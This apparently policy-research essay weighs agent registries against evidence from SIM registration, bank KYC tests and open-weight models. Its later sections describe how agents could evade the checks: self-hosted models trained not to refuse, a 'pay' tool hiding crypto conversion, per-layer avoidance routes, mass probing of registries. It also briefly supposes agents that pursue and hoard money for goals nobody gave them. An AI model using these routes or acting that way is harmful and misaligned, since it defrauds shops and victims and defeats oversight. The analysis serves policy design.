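Countries differ in what operators do with a SIM user's details. Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes mandatory SIM registration, cites GSMA's breakdown of the 155 countries that had such laws in January 2020. In 81% of them, operators keep the details and hand them over on request. In another 6%, operators pass them to the government or the regulator unprompted. Only 12% have operators check the details against a central government database. Elsewhere, a seller usually checks them by looking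 at a document, according to GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016).

A new SIM card gets no service until someone registers it, and an existing card that is still unregistered at the deadline loses service. In Mexico, a suspended line can still call emergency and public information numbers and receive earthquake warnings, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026).

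Even an honest registration may name the wrong person. GSMA notes that in many countries the head of a household buys the phones and activates the cards for everyone. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) reports on interviews in Kenya and Tanzania, including some with people whose cards were in someone else's name. Both they and people with their own cards overwhelmingly supported registration, mostly because they thought it made them safer. But six participants, five of them in Tanzania, felt that it could push people into using other people's cards, at some risk to both the user and the registered owner. An agent registry would have similar entries, such as a parent's registration for an agent that a teenager uses. Such an entry does no harm unless something goes wrong and the police question the parent.

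### No evidence of less crime, and few attempts to find any

The best-known claim about SIM registration is that there is no evidence it reduces crime. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* reported this in November 2013. The 2016 paper narrowed the claim slightly, finding "no empirical evidence" that registration "directly" reduces crime, and GSMA's current policy page still uses that wording.

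GSMA has a financial interest in the question of whether SIM registration reduces crime. The nearly 800 operators it represented in 2016 have to pay for registration and lose customers who don't complete it. GSMA reported that nobody had shown a fall in crime, which is weaker evidence than measuring crime and finding no change. Privacy International, Mexican activists and Philippine journalists have since quoted GSMA, so the claim can seem to have several independent sources when it has one.

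Krishnakumar's law review article *Missed Connections* offers some independent support. It found that governments had presented no empirical evidence of a security benefit from registration, and that the evidence they did present was largely anecdotal. It adds that there is no public evidence that anonymous phones do more harm than registered ones.

After the London bombings of July 2005, British police, intelligence agencies and phone companies concluded in a confidential report that compulsory SIM registration would bring no significant new benefit to investigations. In 2012 the European Commission asked member states for evidence of benefits and found none that would justify a common European rule. GSMA cites both conclusions, and they deserve more weight than its own because police forces rarely turn down information about suspects. But they come from rich countries where investigators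 already had other ways to trace a phone.

No published econometric study seems to have tested whether SIM registration reduces crime. The closest study examines its harm to rural businesses. In November 2013 Niger cut off 1.7 million of its 5.4 million lines, according to AFP's *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime* (2013). *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises* (Annan and Sanoh, 2017) estimates that rural households that lost the use of mobile phones in this cut-off became about 33 percentage points less likely to run a business outside farming. A rule that does this much harm would have to prevent a lot of crime to be worthwhile.

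### Mexico tries again

Mexico introduced a SIM registry in 2009 and repealed it three years later. The Senate's reasons included a 40% rise in extortion calls recorded each day and an 8% rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. Violence between drug cartels was increasing at the time and there was no comparison group, so neither figure shows that the registry caused harm, or even that it had no effect.

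The Senate's other reasons are more useful for judging an agent registry. It thought the law had wrongly assumed that criminals would use cards registered to themselves or their accomplices. Operators sold cards through thousands of distributors, who could not always check what customers told them. Customers had no incentive to update their details, so the records went out of date. The registry may also have encouraged people to steal phones or bring in unregistered cards from abroad, and it could lead the police to an innocent victim of identity theft.

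A second attempt in 2021 would have added biometric data, but the Supreme Court struck it down the following year. The third began on 9 January 2026. Mexico Business News' *CRT Issues Rules for Linking Mobile Lines to CURP, Photo ID* (2026) reports that every line must now be linked to an identifiable person or company, and that the regulator says it wants to end the anonymity that helps people commit crimes. The CURP is Mexico's population registry code.

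Fewer than half of Mexico's lines were registered shortly before the 30 June deadline, so the government replaced it with a series of cut-off dates from August to December, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*. By late November people had registered 104.1 million lines. Cuarto Poder puts this at 86.8% of the lines the regulator expected, but also cites a consultancy's estimate of 157.1 million active lines in the middle of the year, which would make the share about 66%. El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026) reports that Mexico lost 7.6 million lines in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those were presumably spare cards that their owners didn't bother to register.

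The total also includes lines that customers did not register themselves. The regulator allowed operators to link contract lines to an identity without asking the customer, and *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes complaints from customers who found out afterwards. These entries identify the contract holder, who may not be the person using the phone.

José Flores of R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, expects the new registry to displace crime. In El Punto Crítico's *Alertan que registro telefónico con CURP elevaría robo de identidad* (2026), he predicts black markets for SIM cards on social media, more phone theft and more impersonation.

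Mexico accidentally created a good way to test this by basing each phone number's cut-off date on its last digit. Numbers ending in 7, for example, had until 30 November. The last digit is unrelated to the owner's honesty, so researchers could compare extortion calls from numbers past their deadline with calls from numbers that still had time. They would also need to track all extortion attempts, including those made through messaging apps or from abroad, in case extortionists moved to numbers with a later deadline.

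### The Philippines: cartoon characters and 30,000 cards

The Philippines passed its SIM Registration Act in October 2022, and by 30 July 2023 people had registered about 114 million cards. Two days later the police raided a gaming company and seized 30,000 cards along with equipment for cryptocurrency fraud. Random tests showed that cards from the haul were already active, according to Rappler's *Exposed consumer data fuels black market in SIM cards* (2023). An investigator said that many had received the proceeds of crime through payment apps. The general counsel of the mobile operator Globe spoke of a "sale of identity", meaning that other people, who would be called straw registrants in the case of agents, had registered the cards and sold them on.

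Others may not have needed a real person. In September 2023 the National Bureau of Investigation told the Senate that it had registered a SIM card with an ID showing a smiling monkey. Global Voices reports that another agency did the same a week later with IDs showing Bart Simpson and Monkey D. Luffy, a Japanese cartoon character. Nobody was comparing the photos with a government database. Senator Grace Poe, who co-authored the law, blamed poor enforcement and proposed that applicants take a live selfie.

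The 30,000 cards were less than 0.03% of those registered. A register with no other false entries would have been more than 99.9% accurate but still useless against this company. An auditor who checked 1,000 entries at random would probably have found none of the seized cards. Auditors of an agent registry should therefore start with the agents that victims report and count how often the record leads to the person who was using the agent.

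It is unclear what happened to scams overall. By early September 2023 the telecoms regulator had received more than 45,000 complaints about scam texts and calls since the law passed, but without a figure for the period before, this is weak evidence of a trend. Police recorded a 42.9% fall in cybercrime after the law took full effect, according to Manila Bulletin, which is the strongest statistic in favour of any of these laws. But recorded crime can also fall because victims stop reporting it. Daily Tribune's *Why scams run rings around SIM registration* argued in January 2026 that fraud had persisted, often by shifting to other platforms, but it gives no count of scams to compare with the police figure.

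### Fingerprints in Pakistan

Pakistan made it much harder to register a SIM card under an invented name. After the Taliban attacked a school in Peshawar in December 2014, the government required people to confirm their existing SIM cards with a fingerprint. Customers showed their ID and scanned a finger at shops and mobile vans, and those whose print did not match the government's database lost their SIM cards (AP, 2015).

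Operators had installed scanners at 60,000 shops. In about six weeks, the first stage confirmed 72 million SIM users and cancelled more than 10 million cards, according to Identity Week. The number of mobile subscribers fell from 140 million in June 2014 to 115 million a year later, Biometric Update reports. As in Mexico, many of the missing lines were probably spare cards, and some belonged to people without the right documents.

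A check against a government database would have rejected the name Bart Simpson, but it can't stop a dishonest seller from asking a real customer to scan a finger twice and activating a second card in that customer's name. In 2019, counter-terrorism police in Karachi said they had arrested seven people, including a former police official, over the use of stolen identities to activate cards for criminals, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *How a gang duped the biometric system to get SIM cards* (2019). Biometric Update reports another case, in which the authorities raided an operator's franchise and found 13 illegally activated cards and the biometric devices used to activate them.

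These cases show that fraud continued despite the fingerprint checks, but not how common it was. The checks probably raised the price of a false registration, which is useful even if some criminals can still afford it. Their effect on militant attacks is unknown and hard to estimate because the Pakistani army was fighting the Taliban at the same time.

The checks also had a benefit unrelated to crime, because customers could use a verified card to open a mobile payment account without visiting a bank. CGAP's *Unlocking Financial Inclusion Using Biometrically Verified SIMs* reports that the number of these accounts rose from 5 million to 15 million in 2015, and that customers opened about half of the new ones this way. Such a benefit gives honest people a reason to register accurately, but also makes a false registration more valuable to a fraudster.

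### Three ways around a SIM registry

Criminals who want to avoid registering a SIM card in their own name can buy one registered by someone else, use a foreign card, or contact victims over the internet. These methods differ in how much evidence they leave for the police.

The simplest form of identity laundering is selling SIM cards that are already registered under another name. Rappler reports that police arrested two people accused of selling such cards, the first arrests under the Philippine law, and seized 100 cards in fictitious names, reportedly linked to a payment app. In June 2022, Malaysian police broke up a similar group that had activated cards with other people's personal data. Criminals in Tanzania also buy pre-registered cards, and the vendors who register them face little quality control, according to The Citizen's *Has simcard registration achieved objective?*. Some Australian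 criminals reportedly bought phone shops to secure their own supply of cards.

SIM registries can themselves be a source of identities for false registrations. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* reports that in August 2022 a hacker offered what appeared to be 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including national identity numbers. Anyone who obtained them could have tried to register new cards in the names of the people listed.

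A foreign card works by roaming on a local network, and may come from a country that doesn't require registration. Xinhua, China's state news agency, acknowledged this weakness when China tightened its rules in 2016, according to China Daily (2016). Xinhua also noted that the rules could not stop fake base stations, which imitate a phone mast and send messages straight to nearby phones. The local operator can see that a roaming card is foreign and could treat it with more suspicion, though this would inconvenience tourists. The equivalent for agents would be a registration from a country with lax checks. Shops could accept, refuse or limit agents registered there.

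Internet messaging bypasses the registry more completely. Many apps ask for a phone number only when the user opens an account, and then work over any internet connection, so a fraudster may need a SIM card for just a few minutes. The person who writes to the victim can be in a call centre on another continent. If enough fraudsters switch to these apps, the registry may make them harder to find than they were before the law, because a mobile operator can tell the police which masts an unregistered phone used and which numbers it called, but can't give them the same information about someone using an encrypted app.

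### Does the record help investigators?

Some supporters of SIM registration say it helps investigators, without promising less crime. Biometric Update's *Pakistan government verifies 53 million SIMs via biometric system* quotes the head of Pakistan's telecoms regulator calling a SIM card "a useful tool for investigation" and not a primary source of crime. This claim is more modest and more plausible, because many offenders are impulsive or careless. Police can quickly identify someone who threatens a former partner from a registered phone, for example.

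In Cyprus, the intelligence service and the police made a similar argument to members of parliament. Politis' *Anonymity of Prepaid SIMs Set to End After Law Enters Force* reports that they described specific cases and argued that ending anonymity would help them prevent and solve serious crimes, especially organised ones. The session was closed, so outsiders can't judge how much a name would have helped. Detailed public accounts of crimes that a SIM registry solved are hard to find, perhaps because registration is rarely decisive or because the police prefer not to explain how they catch people.

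Criminals value anonymous phones. In 2003 a Swiss politician, Doris Leuthard, told parliament that prepaid phones featured in 60–70% of interceptions and in at least 90% of organised crime cases. But people who value anonymity that much are the most likely to pay for a SIM card registered in someone else's name.

Investigators can also learn a lot from a phone without knowing whose name is on the record. Before Niger enforced registration, its investigators followed phones and SIM cards from Niger through Nigeria to Mali and found the number of an intermediary between two terrorist groups, according to a police source quoted by AFP. They could connect events because the identifiers stayed the same. An agent registry could help investigators in the same way if each agent kept one identifier across many shops, but this would lose the privacy that pairwise identifiers provide.

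Nigeria shows what can happen when a registry holds names but the police struggle to use them. It links SIM cards to national identity numbers and in 2022 blocked about 73 million unlinked lines, as MyJoyOnline reports. Yet kidnappers continue to demand ransoms, and the number of victims rose by 31% to 2,452 in 2024, according to figures from the consulting firm Nextier in EUAA's *Banditry and kidnappings*. Kidnapping might have risen more without the registry. But in TechCabal's *When every call leaves a trail*, a former military spokesman says that tracking depends on coordination between the army, civilian agencies and operators, which can cause delays in urgent cases. A security expert in HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria’s Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage* also thought that the security agencies were failing to use the data they had.

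Speed would matter even more for agents, which can finish a fraud and disappear within minutes. Lawmakers who want an agent registry to help investigators should therefore decide who may search it, on what legal grounds, and how quickly its operator must respond. They should also fund enough investigators to follow up the results.

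## Checking what gatekeepers do: customer checks in banking

A mobile operator can cut off every unregistered SIM card on its network, but a default-deny rule for agents would rely on thousands of shops, platforms and payment companies, each of which loses a sale when it turns an agent away. Banks have worked under a similar arrangement for about three decades, since know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to refuse customers they can't identify, however profitable. Researchers have tested such rules by posing as suspicious customers.

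### What a bank has to do

Suppose that a fraud ring sets up a company and applies for a bank account in the company's name. The bank has five duties:

1. Identify the customer, by asking for the company's name, address and registration details.
2. Verify the answers against evidence, such as a certified copy of a passport.
3. Find the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the company. This may not be the director who signs the forms.
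4. Monitor the account for payments that don't fit what the bank knows about the customer.
5. Report suspicious payments to a national agency, usually without telling the customer.

The authorities can fine a bank that neglects these duties, as Aziani and Nazzari (2023) explain in *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture*. More than 180 countries have committed to the international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). These standards call for a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more closely.

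The proposals for agents mostly copy the first three duties. Few would require the shop to monitor what the agent does afterwards or report it to anyone.

### Posing as customers

Criminals who want a bank account without their name on it often start with a shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business. Firms called corporate service providers sell shell companies, sometimes for only a few hundred dollars. International standards require each company to be traceable to its owner, which in practice means the provider has to collect proof of identity.

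Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether providers that set up companies check their customers' identities. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking how much it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents they would need. They randomly assigned different versions of the email, so any large difference in the replies should come from the wording.

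In the low-risk version, the consultant lived in a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and mentioned work in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that was a warning sign under international guidelines. Other versions included an offer of extra money for confidentiality or a mention of penalties for breaking the rules.

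Across the whole experiment, 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification. One provider told a customer presented as a terrorism risk that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25". The table gives the results outside the main US sample, as percentages of the emails sent.

| Version of the email | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
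|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Corruption | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Terrorism | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| Extra payment | 50% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 6% |
| Penalties mentioned | 50% | 8% | 16% | 19% | 8% |

Findley and colleagues stress that the corruption email made providers less likely to ask for certified documents. Most of that drop occurred because fewer providers replied at all. Among those that did reply, about a third asked for certified documents whether the customer looked harmless (34%) or corrupt (33%).

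When offered extra money, fewer providers asked for certified documents, but fewer also waived documents altogether, though the second difference could be due to chance. Mentioning FATF's penalties made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority (the IRS) cut from 11% to 8% the share of emails that led to an offer without documents, perhaps because American firms have to deal with the IRS.

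The researchers tested whether silence was a way of refusing risky customers by sending providers that had never replied a follow-up that asked only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with risk, though the corruption and terrorism emails evidently caused some of it.

The experiment is a limited test of gatekeepers. The researchers never bought a company, so a provider that asked for no documents by email might still have required a passport before completing the sale. Many countries, including the United States, also did not regulate providers. Of the American replies, 41.5% included no request for documents, but that mostly shows what firms do when they have no duty to check.

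Providers did much better where governments regulated them. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about eight in rich countries. In eight countries, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no provider offered one. Gatekeepers can evidently check customers if a regulator licenses them and audits their records.

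### Banks and risky customers

Banks have had a legal duty to check customers for much longer than most company providers. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks by setting up real shell companies and asking for accounts. They formed 12 companies in places that suggested different risks, from New Zealand to the British Virgin Islands and Pakistan, and wrote to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021).

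Banks refused more often, and more often did not reply, when a company showed signs of terrorist financing. Otherwise, they barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a fraud ring could have sent its lawyer's passport.

Banks were no keener on a company with revenue of $30 million than on one with $500,000, so greed doesn't seem to explain how they responded. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines and give most strangers the same answer. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, made a similar complaint in 2019, when he said that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and spoke of a tick-box process.

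Profit may matter more once a customer is bringing in money. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises a long review of the evidence, which found that nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines over money laundering and that many of the violations involved the board of directors. The review also found that big fines do not lower banks' share prices. Directors therefore have little reason to turn away a lucrative client.

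### When the customer is a company

Governments have tried to make shell companies less useful by requiring them to report their owners. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) examined whether stricter rules had helped by comparing the first company experiment with a repeat in 2020–21. The share of emails that led to an offer without any documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two samples are not directly comparable, because the researchers had searched for providers more thoroughly the second time and some firms had left the business. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that untraceable companies had become scarce.

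They also compared the strictness of each country's laws in 2010 with how its providers behaved in the first experiment. Providers in stricter countries did better, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

Public ownership registers, like SIM card registers, can contain false details. When Findley and colleagues wrote, Britain did not require proof for entries in its company register, which included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

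The United States also passed an ownership reporting law, the Corporate Transparency Act, but narrowed it in March 2025. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury agency that collects the reports, exempted companies formed in the United States, so the law applied mainly to foreign companies registered to do business there. FinCEN says its deregulation in fiscal year 2025 saved businesses $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. That figure includes savings from other changes, and it doesn't measure what investigators lost.

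This matters for agents because a principal can be a company. If an agent registry accepted a Delaware company as the principal without recording its owners, a defrauded shop could trace the agent to the company but not to the people behind it. The A-corp register that Arbel and colleagues propose would list owners, but this solves the problem only if somebody verifies them.

### What the checks achieve, and at what cost

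Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the anti-money laundering system reduces criminal finances by less than 0.1% and costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes figures of about $3 billion recovered each year out of an estimated $3 trillion, against more than $300 billion in compliance costs.

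The $3 trillion is especially uncertain. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the United Nations, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) pooled earlier studies and estimated criminal income at 3.6% of the world economy in 2009, or $2.1 trillion. About $1.6 trillion of that was available for laundering. Applying the same 3.6% to the larger economy of the late 2010s gives roughly Pol's total. Pietschmann and Walker warn that no method of measuring laundering is a "gold standard". The laundered share could exceed 5% of the economy if tax and customs offences were included, and would fall to about 1% if only cross-border crime were counted.

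The IMF's *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026) still puts illicit finance at roughly 2–5% of the world economy and concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced it. That range dates from 1998. Applying the same percentages to a growing economy makes laundering appear to grow as fast as the economy, whether or not the checks work.

Even if Pol's weak estimate of criminal income is off by a factor of two, the authorities recover only a tiny share of that income. The share would be 0.2% if criminal income were half Pol's figure and 0.05% if it were twice that figure. Pietschmann and Walker also arrived at about 0.2%, for 2009. British figures look similar. A guest commentary for RUSI, a security think tank, compares the £360 million that the authorities denied to suspected criminals in 2024–25 with laundering that may run to hundreds of billions of pounds a year.

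A more serious objection is that recovered money is a poor measure of success. If the checks had prevented a further $300 billion of criminal income, the recovery rate would be almost the same, even though the checks might well have been worth their cost. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive".

Deterrence should still have some observable effect. If banks were hard to fool, criminals would pay more to launder their money. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) found no evidence that laundering was becoming rarer, harder or more expensive in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, the review that the blog summarises. But they found evidence that the system helps the authorities prosecute criminal enterprises.

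The best support for this comes from the reports that banks file. IRS criminal investigators searched these filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, according to IRS (2026), but searching is routine, so that number is weak evidence that the filings are useful. Better evidence comes from Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, which reports that 89% of the cases had filings tied to the suspect and 11.7% began with a filing. Investigators might have missed some of that 11.7% without the banks' filings.

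FinCEN also gives awards for cases that used bank reports. The investigations nominated in one year led to 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. These are the standout cases, and nobody knows how many would have failed without the reports. Anthony (2026), a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute, says FinCEN has not published all the data outsiders need to judge the system.

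More reports are not necessarily better. American firms filed a record 4.1 million in 2025, up about 8% from 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). A bank risks a fine for missing a suspicious payment but loses little by reporting an innocent one, so it has good reason to report too much. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Holmby, Rose and Jensen, 2025) found that in the European Union, extra reports had diminishing returns at best, and at worst little or no relationship with convictions. The study looked only at laundering convictions, so it would have missed cases where a bank report helped convict someone of another crime, such as drug trafficking.

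### Where the money goes instead

A criminal who can't get an account in their own name can use other methods, such as a shell company, which keeps the money in the banking system but hides its owner. Other methods avoid banks. The IMF says that much laundering now goes through trade schemes and informal value transfer, and that bank reports increasingly fail to reflect this. In a trade scheme, two companies might invoice $1 million for goods worth $200,000, which moves the other $800,000 across a border disguised as payment for the goods.

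In an informal transfer, a customer hands cash to a broker in one country, and the broker's partner pays out the same amount in another. No money moves between the brokers until they settle their debts. Some now settle in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Kroll's *The Money Laundering Surge Crypto Enforcement Gaps* reports that Chinese laundering networks handled more than $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, about 20% of the world's total.

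That implies a total of around $80 billion, only 5% of even the UN's $1.6 trillion figure for 2009. The comparison is rough because analysts can count only the cryptocurrency they have recognised as criminal, but most launderers apparently still use companies, trade and cash. Bank checks may not be troublesome enough to make them switch to cryptocurrency.

It is also unclear how much of this is displacement. Informal brokers were moving money long before banks had to identify their customers, and cryptocurrency has attracted criminals for other reasons, such as speed. In Kroll's clearest example of displacement, Venezuela's state oil company used the stablecoin Tether to keep selling crude oil abroad despite sanctions. A seller whom banks refuse outright has a much stronger reason to move money outside the banking system than one who can get past their checks with a shell company.

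### Who would check agents

A shop's check on an agent could be more reliable than a bank's check on a customer, because banks have to weigh risks, which they do badly, while deciding whether a registration is valid takes no judgement. Software can do it the same way every time, and a regulator could test compliance cheaply by sending unregistered agents to shops and counting the sales. Shops may still de-risk by refusing all agents. ICIJ reports that, with some high-risk customers, banks seemed to prefer a simple yes or no to a background check.

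Whoever issues a registration would have the difficult job of verifying the principal first. That might be a government office, but Hadfield and colleagues suggest third-party registries. If these registries compete for customers, they will resemble the company providers in the experiments, and a fraudster will need to find only one careless registry.

Agents would make the search easier, because an agent can email all 3,773 providers in an afternoon, while a person might give up after a dozen. If 1% of that many registries skipped the check, a fraudster's agent would soon find the 38 or so that did. A high average rate of compliance therefore offers little protection. It would be safer to license a few registries, regularly test them with false applicants and close any that fail.

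Reporting is the part of the banking system with the best evidence behind it. Banks' reports give investigators leads and supporting evidence, while there is little sign that refusing unidentified customers has reduced crime. A rule that made large platforms keep records of agents' orders and report suspicious patterns might help the police more than one that made them turn away unregistered agents. Platforms would also collect a lot of information about innocent people, and the American experience with bank reports suggests that they would send far too many reports.

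### Agents and cryptocurrency

Agents could move elsewhere faster than launderers can, because software can open a cryptocurrency wallet without visiting a bank or showing a passport. Hadfield and colleagues are wary of tight payment limits partly because the limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency. They consider it particularly dangerous because it has no identity checks of its own, little oversight and no way to reverse a payment. This shift is a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents switch to cryptocurrency when a bank or shop refuses them.

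The move to cryptocurrency could raise or lower m, the harm each displaced use does in the formula for total harm. A victim who pays in cryptocurrency can't ask the bank to reverse the payment, which raises m. But cryptocurrency suits shopping much less than blackmail. Few camera shops accept it, so an agent with only a wallet has less to buy and fewer businesses to cheat, which lowers m.

Hadfield and colleagues regard extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks across the economy as "onerous" and hard to do evenly. They suggest that AI companies instead finetune their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly approved it. For example, if a shop refused such an agent's card payment and another seller offered to take stablecoins, the agent would stop and ask its principal.

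This proposal would work well for careless principals, who might otherwise learn about the wallet only after the money had gone. It is cheap and needs no new law, and a few large developers could cover most commercial agents. It does much less about fraud, because it leaves approval to the human in charge, and a fraudster using a commercial agent can give that approval.

The proposal fails almost completely when the fraudster also controls the training. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can train it not to refuse, but they may not need to. They could give the agent a tool labelled "pay" and have ordinary software convert the money, so that the agent never sees anything to refuse.

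Agents that pursue money for goals nobody gave them are a harder case. Their developer may have trained them to refuse cryptocurrency, but presumably also trained them not to hoard money, and that training failed. The refusal of cryptocurrency might still hold because it is more specific, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

For these agents and for determined fraudsters, the remaining checkpoint is the exchange, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges in many countries have KYC duties too, and their record resembles the banks'. Binance, one of the largest, paid $4.3 billion over violations, as Global Anticorruption Blog notes. Most cryptocurrencies also record every payment publicly, so investigators can follow money between wallets and wait for it to reach an exchange that has its customer's name on file. But an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on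 computing power never has to use an exchange.

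## Agents run on open-weight models and private hardware

Open-weight models are the most obvious unregistered channel, but to order a camera, for example, a model still needs software to act through, a computer to run on, a way to pay and a shop that accepts the order. A fraudster who downloads an open-weight model to avoid registering has to buy computing power from somebody, unless they already own a suitable computer. An agent that buys computing power with cryptocurrency it has earned also needs a seller.

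### Who could refuse an agent

A self-hosted agent is one whose principal runs the model on owned or rented hardware. The table shows who could refuse an unregistered agent at each layer, and how a self-hosted agent might avoid that refusal.

| Layer | Who could refuse | How a self-hosted agent avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that runs the model | Uses a downloaded copy |
| Agent software | The software's maker | Uses open-source or home-made software |
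| Computing power | Cloud companies | Runs on the principal's own machine, or on one it has broken into |
| Payment | Banks and card companies | Uses a stolen card or cryptocurrency |
| Services | Shops, platforms, email providers | Passes for a person, finds a service that doesn't check, or breaks in |

The developer of a closed model can ask for a registration when a customer opens an account, and can close the account later. A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses that control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that people can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them.

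The developer of an open-weight model can therefore refuse access only before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai would be unable to recall the weights once it released them.

Under Hadfield's register of advanced models, commercial buyers might have to check a model's registration every time they use it. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal work should have to check too. Even if the law required it, the business would be checking its own compliance.

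Agent software is the program that passes a model's decisions to a browser or an email account and reports back what happened. It is probably the least useful layer for a registry. Its maker could build in a registration check, but a programmer can delete the check from open-source software, and a good coding model can write replacement software without one.

Payment looks like a more promising point at which to check registration, but a bank sees only the account holder. When an agent pays with a stolen card, the bank sees the victim's account. Like the shop, the bank can't refuse unregistered agents unless it knows that an agent is paying.

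The number of layers an agent needs depends on its task. Card fraud needs a shop and somewhere to send the goods. Blackmail needs a way to send messages and collect money, while breaking into a computer may need only an internet connection. The only thing all three need is a computer that can run the model.

### What it takes to run a good model

The best open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a typical laptop. The chipmaker AMD describes running the model on one server with eight of its AI accelerators, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. That is data-centre equipment, but a company or a successful fraud ring could easily afford one such server.

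In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less, as its *Open-weight models* summarises. If that still holds, a good gaming computer can now run a model about as capable as the leading models of late 2025. Agents built on those models could already browse and shop.

A fraudster could also rent access to a model. AISI compared the cost of long simulated cyberattacks in which each model processed 100 million tokens, or fragments of text. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. A fraudster who makes a few hundred dollars from each stolen camera can afford any of the three.

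Cloud companies are still in the best position to check whom a self-hosted agent acts for. A fraudster downloads a model only once but needs computing power every day, so the cloud company has repeated chances to refuse service. It also already bills the customer.

The threshold for the rule is hard to set. Covering only customers who rent computing power on a large scale would miss someone who rents one server, which can run many agents at once, but covering every rented server would catch a great many students and small businesses. A cloud company may also know that a customer has rented eight accelerators without knowing what they are running, and someone who runs agents on their own hardware doesn't have to deal with a cloud company.

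### How far behind open models are

How useful unregistered agents are depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier.

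The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so any figure depends partly on the measurement date. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. Mozilla champions open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

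The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider in cybersecurity. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

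Newer models have not closed the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

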